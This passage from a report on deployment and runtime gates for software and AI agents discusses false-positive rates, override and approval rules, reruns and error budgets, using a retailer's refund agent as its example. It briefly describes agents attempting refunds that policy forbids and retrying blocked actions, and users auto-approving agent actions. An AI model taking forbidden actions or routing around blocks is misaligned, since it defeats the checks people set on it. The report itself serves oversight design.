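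The timing of another change is more troubling because Anthropic loosened a security standard shortly before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed its "ASL-3" standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated the standard for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the change and described it as minor, and the earlier standard may have been unrealistic.

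Over the next few years, large developers will probably amend safety rules that block a release far more often than they openly break them. Most amendments will come with a plausible technical reason, and some of those reasons will be right. This prediction would be wrong if companies started releasing models while admitting they had not met their own published requirements, or if they regularly kept their rules unchanged and accepted long delays.

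## Designing blocks that developers act on

The retailer can make failed checks harder to dismiss, even though it can't remove the deadlines that tempt its developers to dismiss them. Developers are more likely to act on a check that is usually right, reports a problem while they are still working on the change, and makes the problem easy to understand and fix. Much of the evidence comes from static analysis tools at Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

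### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Starting in 2006, a small team at Google tried three times to get engineers to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for common mistakes in Java programs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) explains why all three attempts failed.

In Google's first attempt, FindBugs ran every night over the company's entire codebase and listed its findings on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at them, because the dashboard was separate from their normal work and mixed new problems with old ones.

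The team then sorted the new findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog and reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings. Of those, they filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but described problems too minor to be worth the effort.

Finally, the team showed the findings as comments in code review, where a colleague reads each proposed change before it is merged. The timing was much better, but too many comments seemed useless, and developers lost confidence in the tool. Each developer could also filter the comments, so people on the same project saw different warnings. Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its review software. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2014 only 35 Google developers still used FindBugs, 20 of them just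 once.

### Effective false positives

After these failures, Google built Tricorder, a platform that shows warnings in code review. Its designers judged each check by its *effective false positives*, the warnings on which developers took no positive action. These include correct warnings that the developer doesn't understand or doesn't think worth fixing, but not incorrect warnings that lead the developer to make the suggested change anyway, perhaps because it makes the code easier to read.

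Google requires fewer than 10% of a check's warnings in code review to be effective false positives. The 2018 article admits that its first author chose this number somewhat arbitrarily, though other companies use similar limits. To monitor it, Google gives each warning a "Not useful" button, as well as buttons to request or apply a fix. The not-useful rate is

not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix).

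Google puts a check on probation if its rate is 10% or more, and may switch it off if the rate is above 25%. In late 2014 the rate across all checks was about 5%.

The clicks are an imperfect measure of effective false positives. They miss warnings that developers ignore without clicking, which makes the rate too low. They also miss problems that many developers fix in their own editor, which makes the rate too high. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 5%.

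A safety gate shouldn't adopt Google's definition of an effective false positive unchanged. Some XTech developers knowingly left real passwords in their code, and each warning about them would count as an effective false positive. If the retailer switched off every refund scenario that developers often overrode, developers could get rid of a check by ignoring it. A high rate of effective false positives should instead prompt someone to find out whether the fault lies in the check, its wording or the developers' judgement.

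Wording is often the easiest of these to fix. For one Google tool, 75% of the bug reports came from people who had misread its messages. Another check correctly warned developers that they had passed too many values to a text-formatting function, yet about once a week someone complained that the warning was wrong. These developers had used types of placeholder the function didn't accept, and the complaints stopped when the team stated that restriction in the message.

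### Stricter conditions for breaking the build

Google also adds checks to its compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. A compiler error stops the build, so Google sets a higher standard for these checks than for comments in code review.

| | Comment in code review | Error that breaks the build |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | Under 10% | Essentially none |
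| Repair | Clear, but may take some thought | Easy, and automatic where possible |
| Subject | Anything with a significant effect on code quality | Correctness only, not style |
| Speed | Results within 5 to 10 minutes | Less than 5% added to build time |

Before Google turns on a new compiler error, the team responsible fixes every existing instance of it in the company's code. A developer who then sees the error can't argue, as some did at XTech, that the problem was already there.

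Google found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it aims to show none. A check either breaks the build or appears in code review. Teams can also make particular review warnings block a merge, according to a later account from Google. The teams that ask for this usually have very specific checks with no false positives.

An evaluation that runs a language model can't meet the conditions for breaking a build, because even a sound agent will sometimes fail by chance. The retailer can still copy the clean-up. Before a new refund scenario starts to block changes, the team should run it on the current agent and fix any failure. Otherwise, a fault that someone else introduced will block the first developer to change the prompt.

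### Facebook's list and its comments

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a change in how developers responded to Infer, a tool that finds faults such as likely crashes. At first, Infer ran every night on the code of Facebook's Android app. The team running it chose 20 to 30 findings and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to fix it, but the developers fixed almost none of them.

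The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. The analysis was the same, and the team believed that its false-positive rate was also unchanged, at under 20%. *Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a set of slides about Infer, dates this lesson to 2014.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. Findings from the nightly list interrupted other work, while comments arrived when the developers were already thinking about the code. The comments were also more likely to be about code they had written.

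The difference is far too large to be chance, but this was not a controlled experiment. Facebook didn't randomly assign findings to the list or to code review, and the two groups differed in several ways:

- The list contained old faults in code that was already in use, whereas the comments mostly reported new ones.
- The team chose the listed findings by hand and had to guess who should fix them.
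- A colleague reviewing the change could see the comment and ask for a repair.

Old faults are often less urgent, because the most harmful ones have already caused trouble and been fixed. In Google's surveys, for example, developers considered 74% of the problems the compiler flagged to be real, compared with 21% of similar problems in code that colleagues had already merged. We therefore can't tell from the Infer result how much of the improvement came from timing.

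An agent team can get all these advantages by evaluating each change and reporting new failures to the person who made it. Infer's comments also didn't block anything. At XTech, where the scanner did block, developers removed the secret or abandoned the attempt after about 49% of warnings. The faults the two tools flagged were too different for a strict comparison, but a well-timed warning can evidently lead to more repairs than a block that developers can easily override.

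### How much noise developers tolerate

*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) reports a survey of 375 Microsoft developers about static analysis. Ninety per cent would accept a tool in which 5% of warnings were false, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%. About a fifth wanted results within seconds, and another half were willing to wait a few minutes. Their main complaints were unwanted checks turned on by default, badly worded warnings and false positives.

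Some developers also wanted tools to give the same results every time, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether they had fixed a problem. This consistency is particularly hard to achieve in agent evaluations. After a fix, the retailer's developer should rerun the failed conversations many times to see whether the agent now refuses reliably, before asking for a new verdict on the full set.

Developers' preferences are a poor guide to which faults matter most. Christakis and Bird examined 256 serious incidents in Microsoft's online services and found that reliability errors were the most common cause. Yet developers ranked reliability ninth of the 13 kinds of problem they wanted tools to find. The retailer could reasonably ask its developers how many false alarms they will tolerate, but someone else should help decide which faults the gate checks for.

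Sustained effort can greatly improve precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Every code or configuration change at Meta has to pass health checks that monitor the servers as they receive it. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that owners quickly demoted checks that often raised false alarms. Meta began to show owners how often each check was wrong and let them test a proposed replacement on 30 days of past data. It also improved the default checks, which most owners never changed.

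Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures and found nearly the same rate. However, the paper doesn't report how many faults the checks missed before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from the checks becoming too lenient.

The retailer could improve its grading in a similar way. If it keeps transcripts from earlier evaluations, it can regrade them with a new marking guide and see which verdicts change, without running the agent again.

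### Showing which part of the agent failed

A developer who is told only that the agent scored 84% has little idea what to fix. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested a more informative design on an agent that takes food and drink orders. They divided the ordinary software around the language model into parts, such as the code that matches a customer's words to menu items, and wrote separate tests for each part.

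These tests never call a language model, so the same code always gets the same result. The 225 tests take 2.4 seconds in total and run on every proposed change. If the pass rate for any part falls, the change can't be merged. A single conversation with the live model takes a median of 73 seconds, so the live tests run nightly or before a release.

To check the design, the researchers broke seven parts, one at a time. Breaking six of them lowered the overall pass rate by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, while the pass rate for the broken part fell by 25 to 91 points. A gate that required 90% overall would have let all six faults through. The seventh part supplied information to many others, and breaking it lowered the overall rate by 26 points.

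A broken part was almost bound to fail the tests written for it, as acknowledged in the paper. More usefully, most other tests still passed, so the results pointed to the source of the problem. The broken part had the largest fall in five of the seven cases and one of the three largest in all seven.

The evidence from real faults is less encouraging. The company had changed the agent to stop it placing orders without customers' confirmation. The agent then failed to place many confirmed orders, in about half the rounds during the affected period. A model judge's overall score barely changed, and people found the fault only by reading the conversations. The new tests would have missed it too, because they don't cover the part of the agent that chooses which tool to use. When the researchers restored two other faults from the agent's history, no test failed.

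The suite caught all seven invented faults but would have missed all three real ones. It does mark a part with no tests as "uncovered" instead of giving it a perfect score, so the team can see where such faults might go unnoticed.

Fast tests of this kind wouldn't detect a problem with the retailer's shorter prompt, because they never send the prompt to a model. They would still make a failed live evaluation easier to interpret, because if the refund code passes its own tests, the developer can look first at the prompt.

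Live evaluations also need to record why they failed something. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) studied an agent that builds interactive programs on request. In 32.5% of the cases where a model judge rejected a program, the record contained no reason. Some checks needed to run the program, and the system skipped them if that seemed unsafe. It skipped these checks for 144 of 895 broken programs and one of 972 acceptable ones, and recorded every skip as a pass. A gate should record "did not run" as a separate result, or some of the worst failures will be recorded as passes.

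Maiorano reports that failure traces and labels for each type of problem helped engineers decide what to repair in the marketing assistant. If the retailer's gate showed the failed conversations and the rule each one broke, its developers would probably repair more blocked changes and rerun fewer. The retailer could test this by comparing its logs from before and after it added this information.

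### An audit of runtime gates

A *runtime gate* checks individual actions when an agent is about to take them, whereas a deployment gate checks a new version of the agent before release. If the retailer's agent tries to pay a refund 40 days after purchase, a runtime gate can look up the purchase date and refuse the payment. Because the gate blocks the agent rather than the developer, no one with a release deadline is asking for an exception. The agent can then look for a permitted alternative, but it may just retry the same action.

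In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added runtime gates to a simulated airline agent whose tools would carry out requests that company policy forbade. With four gates, a small, older model completed 42.0% of its tasks correctly, up from 29.6%. A second set of runs showed almost the same improvement.

The researchers also audited these four gates and a fifth candidate. They counted a block as correct if the ideal solution to the task avoided the blocked action.

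| What the gate checked | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer could cancel | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Whether the agent had read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Rules for basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Together, the gates were right in 257 of 320 blocks, or 80%. Without the baggage gate, which was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, the figure would be 92%. The retailer should likewise calculate precision separately for each scenario in its deployment gate, because an overall average can obscure one faulty scenario.

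The cancellation gate's perfect record over 161 blocks may overstate its reliability. The rule of three would put its rate of false blocks below about 2% if the blocks were independent, but the agent attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The researchers also tested the gates on the tasks for which they had written them.

A correct block also doesn't guarantee that the agent completes its task. On one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal reduced the number of tasks completed. But a gate that prevents a forbidden refund may be worth keeping even if the agent then fails to help the customer.

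The gates were designed to let an action through if the gate crashed. This avoids false blocks, but for refunds the retailer might prefer to stop the payment until the gate works again. If a runtime gate reliably prevents forbidden refunds, it becomes less dangerous to release a prompt that sometimes leads the agent to attempt them.

### Precision and missed faults

A team can make almost any check more precise by having it report only the clearest cases, but the check will then miss more faults.

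Xu's data show the size of this trade-off for one check, which looked for script errors in generated programs. It flagged 63 of 235 broken programs and 15 of 315 acceptable ones. A narrower version, which counted only unhandled errors, flagged 39 broken programs and one acceptable one. The table applies these rates to 1,000 programs, 100 of them broken.

| | Broken programs flagged | Acceptable programs flagged | Correct flags |
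|---|---|---|---|
| All script errors | 27 | 43 | 38% |
| Unhandled errors only | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Other script errors | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The narrower check is right much more often but finds 10 fewer broken programs. To avoid missing those, the team could block only on unhandled errors and show the others as warnings or send them to a person. The 85% is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm in the original sample.

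Meta has measured a similar trade-off for code changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a model that ranks changes by their risk of causing a serious incident. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would catch 18.7% of those incidents, while holding back 10% would catch 27.9% and holding back half would catch 84.6%. Each percentage point of changes held back would catch an average of about 3.7% of the incidents over the first 5%, but only about 1.4% between 10% and 50%. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), each organisation within the company can choose its own threshold for this kind of score.

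A complete freeze is at the far end of the trade-off. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes freezes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, that block every change. A freeze stops every change that would cause an incident, but most of the blocks are unnecessary because only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents.

### Which failures should block

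The right balance depends on the harm of a missed fault and the cost of a false block. Let p be the probability that a reported failure is real, H the harm if the team releases a real fault, and C the cost of a false block. Releasing the change costs pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)C if the developers obey. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose a false block costs the retailer £500 in delay and extra work. If a real fault would do £5,000 of harm, the gate should block even if only 10% of its alarms are correct. If the harm would be £50,000, it should block even if only 2% are correct. Requiring 90% of alarms to be correct, as Google does for comments in code review, would minimise the cost only if a missed fault did about £56 of harm.

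Google's limit on false positives makes more sense as a way to keep developers' trust. Its engineers can usually fix a released fault easily, and they stop reading warnings that are often wrong. Facebook tolerates more false positives when a fault could affect security or privacy. At Microsoft, 50.7% of developers were willing to accept more false alarms to find more real problems, while 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms even if that meant finding fewer problems.

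The formula assumes that developers obey every block. In practice, they can often override one, and they are more likely to do so if the check is usually wrong. The next table compares three responses to a failure, under these invented but plausible assumptions:

- Developers fix half of the real faults they are warned about.
- They override 10% of blocks on real faults if the check is usually right, and 50% if it is usually wrong.
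- A review by another person costs £100, and the reviewer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Failure | Chance it is real | Harm if released | Warn | Block | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt reply to a customer | 60% | £300 | £90 | £218 | £138 |
| Forbidden refund in the payment record | 95% | £5,000 | £2,375 | £500 | £578 |
| Possible leak of an address, flagged by a model | 10% | £50,000 | £2,500 | £2,950 | £645 |

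The last three columns give the average cost of each response. The retailer should warn about the curt reply, block the forbidden refund and have a person examine the possible leak before release. For the leak, an ordinary block costs more than a warning, because developers override it half the time and the false blocks still cause delays. If nobody could override the block, its cost would fall to £450 and it would be the best choice, so the decision depends partly on who may approve an override.

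Facebook used a similar arrangement for Zoncolan, its tool for finding security and privacy faults. Zoncolan commented directly on a change when the type of warning was very reliable. Less certain warnings went to a security engineer on call, who could block the change. The rest went onto a list for security staff to review later. Over six months, the tool caught 211 severe problems in proposed changes and 122 in code that developers had already merged, even though only about a third of its categories ran on proposed changes.

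Besides inconclusive verdicts, Bhardwaj's design for agents sends a release to a person if the tests cover too little of the agent's behaviour.

Human review works only if the reviewer has time to examine each case. In the example of the leaked address, nine alarms in ten are false, and a reviewer who sees dozens a day may start to dismiss them out of habit. If the reviewer let through half of the real leaks, the average cost would rise from £645 to about £2,645, slightly worse than a warning. The retailer would then do better to improve the check, for instance by having software search each transcript for other customers' addresses.

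## Rules for exceptions, reruns and ownership

Even a good check will sometimes block a release that should go ahead, so a team has to decide who can make an exception and what happens afterwards. At XTech, the developer who wanted to upload the code decided alone whether to make an exception. GitHub's secret scanner works much the same way by default, but an organisation can require a second person's approval, which GitHub calls delegated bypass.

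### Asking someone else for an override

GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection* explains that the organisation names the people who may override blocks, and everyone else has to ask. Organisation owners and security managers can always override. Suppose a developer without that right tries to upload a file that contains a password:

1. The server blocks the upload. The developer opens a request and adds a comment, for instance on why the password is harmless.
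2. The reviewers receive an email with a link. According to GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection*, they can see who made the attempt and when, the repository and the location of the file.
3. They have seven days to approve or deny the request before it expires.
4. If they approve it, the developer can upload the password. Otherwise the developer has to remove it.
5. The reviewer can explain the decision in a comment. GitHub (2024) added these comments to the audit log as well as to the email that the developer receives.

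The reviewer's comment is optional, according to GitHub's *Reviewing requests to bypass push protection*, so the log may show who approved an override but not why. GitHub's instructions for developers state that an approval also covers later changes that contain the same secret. The seven-day limit applies only to how long a request can wait, so an approved secret can stay in the code for longer than that.

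An organisation can also exempt accounts from the check altogether.

| | Self-service override | Delegated bypass | Exempt account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | A reviewer | Whoever granted the exemption, in advance |
| Delay | Seconds | Up to seven days | None |
| Record | An alert, with one of three reasons | A request, a decision and perhaps a comment | No request |

GitHub's *Enabling delegated bypass for push protection* recommends exemptions only for trusted automation and warns that exemptions may lead to leaked secrets. But GitHub's *Push protection exemptions for roles, teams, and apps* (2026) says an organisation can exempt a whole team. Six days later, GitHub's *Push protection exemptions from repository settings* (2026) announced that administrators could also grant exemptions in a single project's settings. This moves the power to grant the broadest exception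 closer to the people the check is supposed to restrain.

GitHub says delegated bypass maintains oversight while allowing legitimate exceptions. It does not seem to have published a comparison of override rates with and without approval, so the claim that approval reduces overrides rests on GitHub's aim and on common sense. Approval would plausibly reduce overrides because asking a colleague takes more effort than clicking a button, and a weak excuse is more embarrassing when someone will read it.

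The closest experiment tested a milder rule. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 code changes, all from the 5% that a model rated most likely to cause an incident. In the treatment group, the system assigned an extra reviewer. An author who tried to merge the change without approval from that reviewer or another recommended expert saw a warning dialog and could continue by entering any reason, which the system logged. Authors could also clear the warning by adding a way to switch the change off quickly.

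Few authors used the override. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. The trial introduced the reviewer and the dialog together, so their effects can't be separated. It also measured safety with the model's own risk score, and a lower score doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. Still, the result suggests that a team can get more repairs while letting developers make the final decision.

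### Slow approvals and routine approvals

Approval can take a long time. Ge and Zhang measured the wait for 102,878 builds that GitHub had held until a maintainer approved them. The median was 1.5 hours and the mean was 20 hours, so a minority must have waited for days. These maintainers worked on open-source projects and were approving a test run rather than an override, so a company might respond faster. GitHub's dashboard shows the mean, and the gap between the two figures is a reason to record the median as well.

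A fast approver may be accepting everything. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5% and 87.5%, but took a median of 39 seconds instead of 16. A third display, which summarised the combined effect of those steps, had the lowest rate of unsafe approvals (24.2%), but the difference from the log display could be due to chance.

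Suppose an approver who decides as the volunteers did receives 100 override requests, 40 of which concern real faults. With only a short description, the approver lets through 22 of the 40 real faults and 55 of the 60 false alarms. With the policy and the log, the approver lets through 13 real faults and about 52 false alarms. Self-service would let through all 100 requests. The volunteers had no colleague waiting for an answer, and half of the requests they saw were bad. An approver at work may face more pressure and see fewer bad requests, and both make it easier to say yes.

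Careful approval is harder when there are many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users' reviews of agent actions played a part in 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that the requests were good.

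Code reviewers at Meta face a similar problem. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that reviewers handled within 24 hours fell. Meta now approves many low-risk changes automatically so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. The retailer should likewise fix noisy scenarios before it appoints an approver, and show the approver the failed conversations as well as the developer's reason.

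### Checking again after an override

After an override at XTech, at least two further layers of scanning could still block a later build or create a repair task, according to Rahman and colleagues. If a real secret got through, the team had to replace it by a deadline that the project's security experts set. Deleting it was not enough, because anyone with access to the code could already have copied it.

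Rahman and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of all warnings depended on these later scans. They multiplied the share of warnings that developers overrode (51.4%) by the share of survey respondents who planned to leave a real secret in place (14%). This assumes that developers removed every secret they promised to remove and that every reported false alarm really was one, so the true share is probably higher. The study did not measure how many secrets the later scans found.

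At the retailer, software could search each day's payment records for refunds that broke the policy. A developer who overrode the gate to save time would then soon face the same problem again. This works only if someone has to act on the findings. Otherwise developers may ignore them, as they ignored Google's FindBugs dashboard. A later scan also can't undo some harms, such as disclosing a customer's address.

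A developer could also promise a later repair, get a block overridden and then dismiss the security alert. Britain's environment department, Defra, requires approval for both the override and the dismissal, according to its guide *Resolving GitHub security alerts*. The guide also says that staff will simply approve a request if they can, so it is unclear how often they refuse one.

### Quarantine with an owner and a deadline

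A team can quarantine a flaky test. The test still runs and reports its result, but its failures don't block anyone while somebody repairs it. This gives developers an alternative to rerunning the check until it passes.

The risk of quarantining a test is that it never comes out of quarantine. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) found 62 flaky tests across 23 releases of a quantum-computing package, and 52 of them were flaky in more than one release. In Kim and colleagues' data, many disabled tests had stayed off for years.

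Repairs seem to take far less time than that. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that repairs flaky tests automatically. Of 19 developers who estimated how much time it saved them per test, 17 said two days or less. A two-week deadline therefore seems realistic if one named person is responsible for the repair. When the deadline passes, the test should start blocking again unless a second person agrees to delete it.

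A team should quarantine a scenario only if the test or the grading is at fault. If the agent refuses a forbidden refund on some runs and pays it on others, the unstable result is a correct finding about the agent. Someone should also read the transcripts of any quarantined safety scenario, because a real failure in that scenario would no longer block the release.

### Reruns fixed in advance

Developers have little reason to rerun a check until it passes by chance if the gate fixes the number of runs before anyone sees a score and counts every run. Bhardwaj's gate requires the team to set acceptable error rates, the smallest drop worth detecting, and limits on runs and time. For ordinary pipelines, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, which is enough to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more.

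*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) tests learned simulations of the world by collecting four valid verdicts under different settings. Three or four correct verdicts count as a pass, none or one as a failure, and two as inconclusive. If a run crashes, the paper reports the test separately as incomplete. A deployment check for AI agents could treat outages the same way.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) is much stricter about safety rules. It argues that one prohibited action in five attempts is still a breach, so the agent must pass all *k* repeats of every case. Suppose the retailer runs each of its 20 forbidden-refund cases five times. An agent that refuses 99% of the time would pass all 100 runs with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9%, the probability would be about 90%. The rule suits actions that should almost never happen, but it needs a grader that almost never makes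 a mistake.

Developers can evade a limit on reruns with a trivial edit. If they add a comma to the prompt, the server registers a new version and restarts the count. The team should count attempts across all versions of a proposal, and test later attempts on some conversations the developer has not seen.

### Ownership of the threshold

A check is harder to weaken when someone other than the blocked developer sets the pass mark. One way to enforce this on GitHub is through organisation-level delegated bypass settings, which disable those of individual projects. Meta's automatic approval system excludes AI routines whose names contain words such as "test", so that a person oversees changes to tests.

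*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes putting the gate in the infrastructure that runs the agent, where the application's own code can't bypass it. The gate approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its tests, rejects one that passes less than 80%, and sends anything in between to an authorised person. Under that rule, the retailer's 18 refusals out of 20 (90%) would need a human decision. The three sources describe designs but don't measure whether they stop teams from weakening checks.

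The owner should be someone who has to answer for a failure. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a survey by CloudBees, a software-delivery vendor, in which 93% of organisations had a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code but only 56% said they always enforced it. When such code failed in production, responsibility fell on the chief technology officer or head of engineering in 46% of organisations, and on the developer who released it in 7%. At the retailer, the payments team is a good choice, because it will have to explain any lost money.

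Giving the tests a separate owner fails if that owner has the same deadline as the developer, or knows too little about the product to correct a bad test. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* has experts turn each production failure into a new test and never remove one. This prevents people from deleting a test just because it blocks a release, but the suite would eventually contain tests that contradict current policy, such as the rules for refunds. A better rule would let the owner retire a test after both the old and new versions of the agent have been scored with and without it.

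### Error budgets

An error budget is a set allowance of failures in live use. Once a team has used it up, ordinary releases stop until the product is reliable again. Google's reliability engineers popularised the idea for online services, where the failures are usually minutes of downtime or failed requests. An error budget weakens the incentive to override a failed check, because a fault that slips through today may block the team's next release.

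If the retailer's agent makes ten forbidden refunds in an average month, a budget of ten would be too low, because chance alone would push the total above ten in about 42% of months (assuming the refunds follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events). With a budget of 15, the total would exceed the budget in about 5% of months. The retailer should not set such a budget for leaked addresses, because it should not plan to tolerate any.

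Support for error budgets comes more from engineers' experience than from measurement. The nearest evidence is about code freezes, which also halt releases. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, says the drawbacks of code freezes include a rush to get changes in and risky restructuring of code. Developers who can see an error budget running out might rush in the same way.

Meta has had good results from freezes that stop only risky changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that Meta's winter 2023 freeze held back 16% of changes. Compared with the previous year, developers merged 42% more changes and outages fell by 52%. Other things may have changed between the two winters, so the freeze may not explain all of the improvement. During a major event in 2024, Meta (2025) merged more than 10,000 changes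 that a full freeze would have stopped, with little effect on users. When the retailer's budget runs out, it could similarly stop changes that affect refunds but allow a correction to the opening hours.

An error budget counts only the failures that somebody notices. A team under pressure may also argue that a doubtful refund was allowed, so the people waiting to release the agent should not be the ones who classify refunds.

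### Emergencies and absolute blocks

Banning all overrides is the simplest way to prevent bad ones, but its main drawback is that it also blocks urgent repairs. For example, the retailer's agent might start telling customers that the company has closed. Adding one line to the prompt would fix this, but if the grading model is down, the evaluation can't run. An engineer with access to the live system would then probably add the line there directly, without a test or a log entry. An official override would at least record who bypassed the check and why.

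Some organisations decide in advance how developers can get past a block. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Requesting Temporary Bypass Permissions* lists a critical bug fix as a valid reason to override a block caused by older vulnerabilities. The developer states the reason, the request is granted automatically, and the permission ends after eight hours. Only the prospect of an audit discourages bad requests, but developers don't have to wait for an approver, even at night. Meta used a slower procedure during its freezes. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, a blocked developer could wait for the freeze to end, make the change less risky, or ask managers to accept one of a set of standard reasons.

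No study seems to have counted how often absolute blocks lead teams to use untested routes, but even a little evasion can make these blocks more expensive than human review. In the earlier example of a possible address leak, an absolute block cost an average of £450 per alarm and human review cost £645. One alarm in ten was real and each leak did £50,000 of harm, so if developers deployed a share *x* of the real leaks by another route, the average cost of the absolute block would rise to £450 + £5,000*x*. This would exceed the cost of review once *x* passed about 4%.

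An absolute block is still justified when the harm would be severe and hard to undo, the check is almost never wrong, and the team has another safe way to handle an emergency. An ordinary software test that shows one customer can open another's account meets the first two conditions. The retailer can meet the third by letting any engineer on call restore the previous version or switch off the affected tool without an evaluation. When a language model flags a transcript as possibly containing an address, the flag is too unreliable for an absolute block, so a person should check the transcript.

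### A gate for the customer-service agent

The retailer can now replace its rule of 19 refusals out of 20. It expands the set of forbidden refunds to 50 conversations, and an agent passes if it refuses at least 48. If it refuses fewer, the server runs each conversation twice more and pools all 150 results. The agent then passes if at least 135 are refusals.

If the results are independent and the conversations equally difficult, this rule has about a 0.3% chance of blocking an agent that refuses 95% of the time, and about a 6% chance of passing one that refuses 85% of the time. Under the old rule, those chances were 26% and 18%. The better agent would need the extra runs 46% of the time, so it would use 96 conversations on average.

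| Part of the gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pass | 48 refusals out of 50, or 135 out of 150, and at least 72 of the 80 routine conversations handled correctly |
| Block | Any lower score |
| Human review | A privacy specialist reads any conversation that the grader flags as a possible leak |
| No verdict | An outage or missing grades; the server repeats the run, whatever the score so far |
| Reruns | None after a valid verdict; a revised prompt also faces new conversations |
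| Approver | The head of payments or a deputy, who sees the failed conversations, the policy and the current prompt's results |
| Expiry | An override covers one version for seven days, after which the server restores the previous prompt unless a repair has passed |
| Emergency | The engineer on call can override for eight hours, and the approver reviews the reason the next working day |
| No override | Failed software tests of access to customer accounts |
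| Threshold | The payments team owns it, and a change applies only to future proposals |

The numbers in these rules are starting points. For example, seven days may be too long for a prompt that costs the retailer thousands of pounds a day and too short for a repair that needs another team. The retailer should track four measures and adjust the rules if the results are poor.

| Measure | Calculation |
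|---|---|
| Override rate | Overridden blocks divided by all blocks |
| Rerun rate | Blocked versions that someone ran again after a valid verdict, divided by all blocked versions |
| Share of blocks confirmed | Blocks that an independent reviewer judges correct, divided by all blocks reviewed |
| Time to repair | Median time from a block to a version that passes, with overridden faults counted separately |

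The rerun rate should be close to zero, since the server already makes the extra runs. If developers override many blocks and reviewers confirm a high share of blocks, the approver is letting real faults through. If reviewers confirm few, the retailer should fix the gate before blaming the team for a high override rate. Reviewers should sample repaired blocks as well as overridden ones, because overridden blocks probably include more false alarms.

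If 10% of proposed prompts are unsound, about 97% of the new refund test's blocks should be correct, compared with about 26% under the old rule. A much lower share in practice would suggest errors in the grading or the scenarios. However, the retailer will have to wait for enough blocks to estimate that share well. If reviewers confirm nine of the first 12, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

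All four measures come from the gate's own records, so they would look excellent if developers stopped using the gate. Each night, the retailer should also compare the live prompt, settings and tool permissions with the last version that passed or received an override, and ask about any difference.
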